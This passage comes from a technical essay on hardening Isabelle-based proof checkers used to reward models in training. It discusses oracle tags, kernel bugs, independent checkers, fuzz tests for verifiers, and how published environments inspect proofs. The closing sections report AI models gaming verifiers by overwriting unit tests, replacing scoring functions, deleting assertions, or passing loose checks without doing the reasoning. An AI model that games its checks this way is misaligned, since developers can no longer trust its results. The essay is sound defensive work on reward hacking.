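All these checks rely on the kernel, and Isabelle2026 changes it. In his notes, Makarius mentions minor improvements of "kernel integrity" in the second release candidate but does not explain them, and a search of public sources found no explanation. The developers may have fixed a way of deriving false theorems, added protection against a possible one, or only tidied the code. A serious bug seems less likely because Makarius calls the improvements "minor" and lists them next to some performance tuning.

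A training pipeline can deal with this uncertainty by keeping the text of every rewarded proof and rebuilding the proofs after the final release. If some fail, the pipeline's developers can find out whether the kernel change or something more ordinary is responsible.

A second, independent checker would provide stronger evidence. In *A Formalization and Proof Checker for Isabelle's Metalogic*, Roßkopf and Nipkow (2022) formalised the rules of Isabelle's underlying logic, wrote a program that checks proof terms against them, and proved the program correct in Isabelle/HOL. They ran it on a range of logics and theories. The program could catch a kernel bug that had let an invalid inference through, but it would not help with an oracle result, which has no inferences to check. They describe the program as inefficient, so it is better suited to checking a small sample of proofs than every attempt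 in training.

The checker works together with Isabelle, so it probably does not remove the need to trust Poly/ML either. Makarius has called for a separately maintained checker for higher-order logic in a different programming language system, possibly the verified compiler CakeML. Paulson replied that a mathematician can also check a readable proof by inspecting it without any software. Nobody can read millions of machine-written proofs, but someone could read a few dozen of those that earned a reward, starting with any that seem too short for their theorem.

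### Test the checker before and during training

A checker is a program and can have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing a verifier before training to find out what it wrongly accepts. It describes, for example, a verifier that takes a program's printed output as evidence that the program is correct. An Isabelle pipeline has the same weakness if it treats a line printed by Sledgehammer as a proof without running that line.

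A useful set of tests for Isabelle would include Weisberger's false theorem, a proof with `sorry`, a correct proof that uses an unproved lemma from another file, a true statement proved by `eval`, and a proof with `smt_oracle` on. The checker should reject all of them if its list of permitted oracles is empty. It should also accept ordinary AFP proofs, since a checker that rejects everything would pass the other tests. Running these tests after each update would have exposed the error in Isabelle2025-1 on the first day.

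Some problems with a verifier appear only during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) checked several verifiers of mathematical answers against GPT-4o, which scored responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. When the verifier was a small language model fine-tuned for the task, the reward diverged sharply from GPT-4o's scores after about 450 training iterations. With a rule-based verifier or a model without the fine-tuning, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's scores.

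An Isabelle pipeline that accepts solver answers for speed can, as a second check, rerun a sample of accepted proofs with replay on at each checkpoint. A failed replay does not prove that the solver was wrong, but Isabelle replays nearly all proofs of ordinary library goals when it has enough time. If failures become much more common as training continues, the model may have found something that only the solver accepts. Nitpick can then look for counterexamples to the goals whose proofs failed replay.

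### What published environments inspect

Several published environments let a program send proofs to Isabelle, but none was confirmed to inspect oracle tags. *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)*, the interface that Thor used, includes a set-up for evaluating automated agents. DeepIsaHOL, a European research project, aims in the long term to use Isabelle as an environment for reinforcement learning. It is unclear from either project's description whether its code inspects the tags. Another Python interface lets users run their own ML plugins inside Isabelle, so they could add the check themselves.

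The search algorithm in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* returns a proof script as soon as a proof state has no subgoals left, and it has no step that lists oracles. Nitpick and QuickCheck filter out intermediate states with counterexamples, which should remove many false goals before anything can wrongly accept them. But the algorithm does not test the original statement this way before adding it to the search, and a counterexample search can miss false goals whose smallest counterexamples are large.

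The builders of these systems mostly gave their models existing theorems and used settings under which Isabelle replays solver proofs, so an oracle check would probably change their published scores little. The check matters more once a model chooses its own goals or writes whole files, and receives a reward each time Isabelle reports success.

### Known cases

A limited search found no documented case of a model being rewarded for a false or unproved statement through an Isabelle oracle. Some models may well have been rewarded for true statements that they proved with `eval`. The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, because few groups have trained models against Isabelle and such cases are hard to detect in a pipeline that does not record oracles.

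The LessWrong post reaches a similar conclusion about proof assistants in general. Its writers could not yet think of a case in which an obscure proof of `False` had contributed to a model's exaggerated claims, but they expect such cases to become more likely. They note that the proof assistant Agda had 74 closed and 9 open reports of ways to prove `False`. One commenter objected that proof assistants are still much closer to resisting attack than other systems, and attributed Lean's weaknesses to priorities. He knew of no holes in Lean's kernel and was more worried about the code that Lean can run while it compiles a file.

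Lean has also had a bug similar to Weisberger's example. In versions up to 4.12, the command `apply?` could lose an error message, so Lean seemed to accept a proof of `False`. Lean never added the theorem to its environment, so any later attempt to use it failed. The kernel was sound throughout, but a grader that only looked for error messages would have accepted the proof. Referring to the theorem by name afterwards, as `Check` does in the three-file example, would have caught the problem.

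The evidence that models exploit verifiers is stronger outside proof assistants. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites coding models that overwrote unit tests, replaced scoring functions or deleted assertions. In its own experiments, models had to find a general logical rule that fit positive and negative examples. Models trained with a verifier produced answers that passed it without doing the reasoning the task was meant to require. They didn't need to tamper with the verifier, because its definition of a correct answer was too loose.
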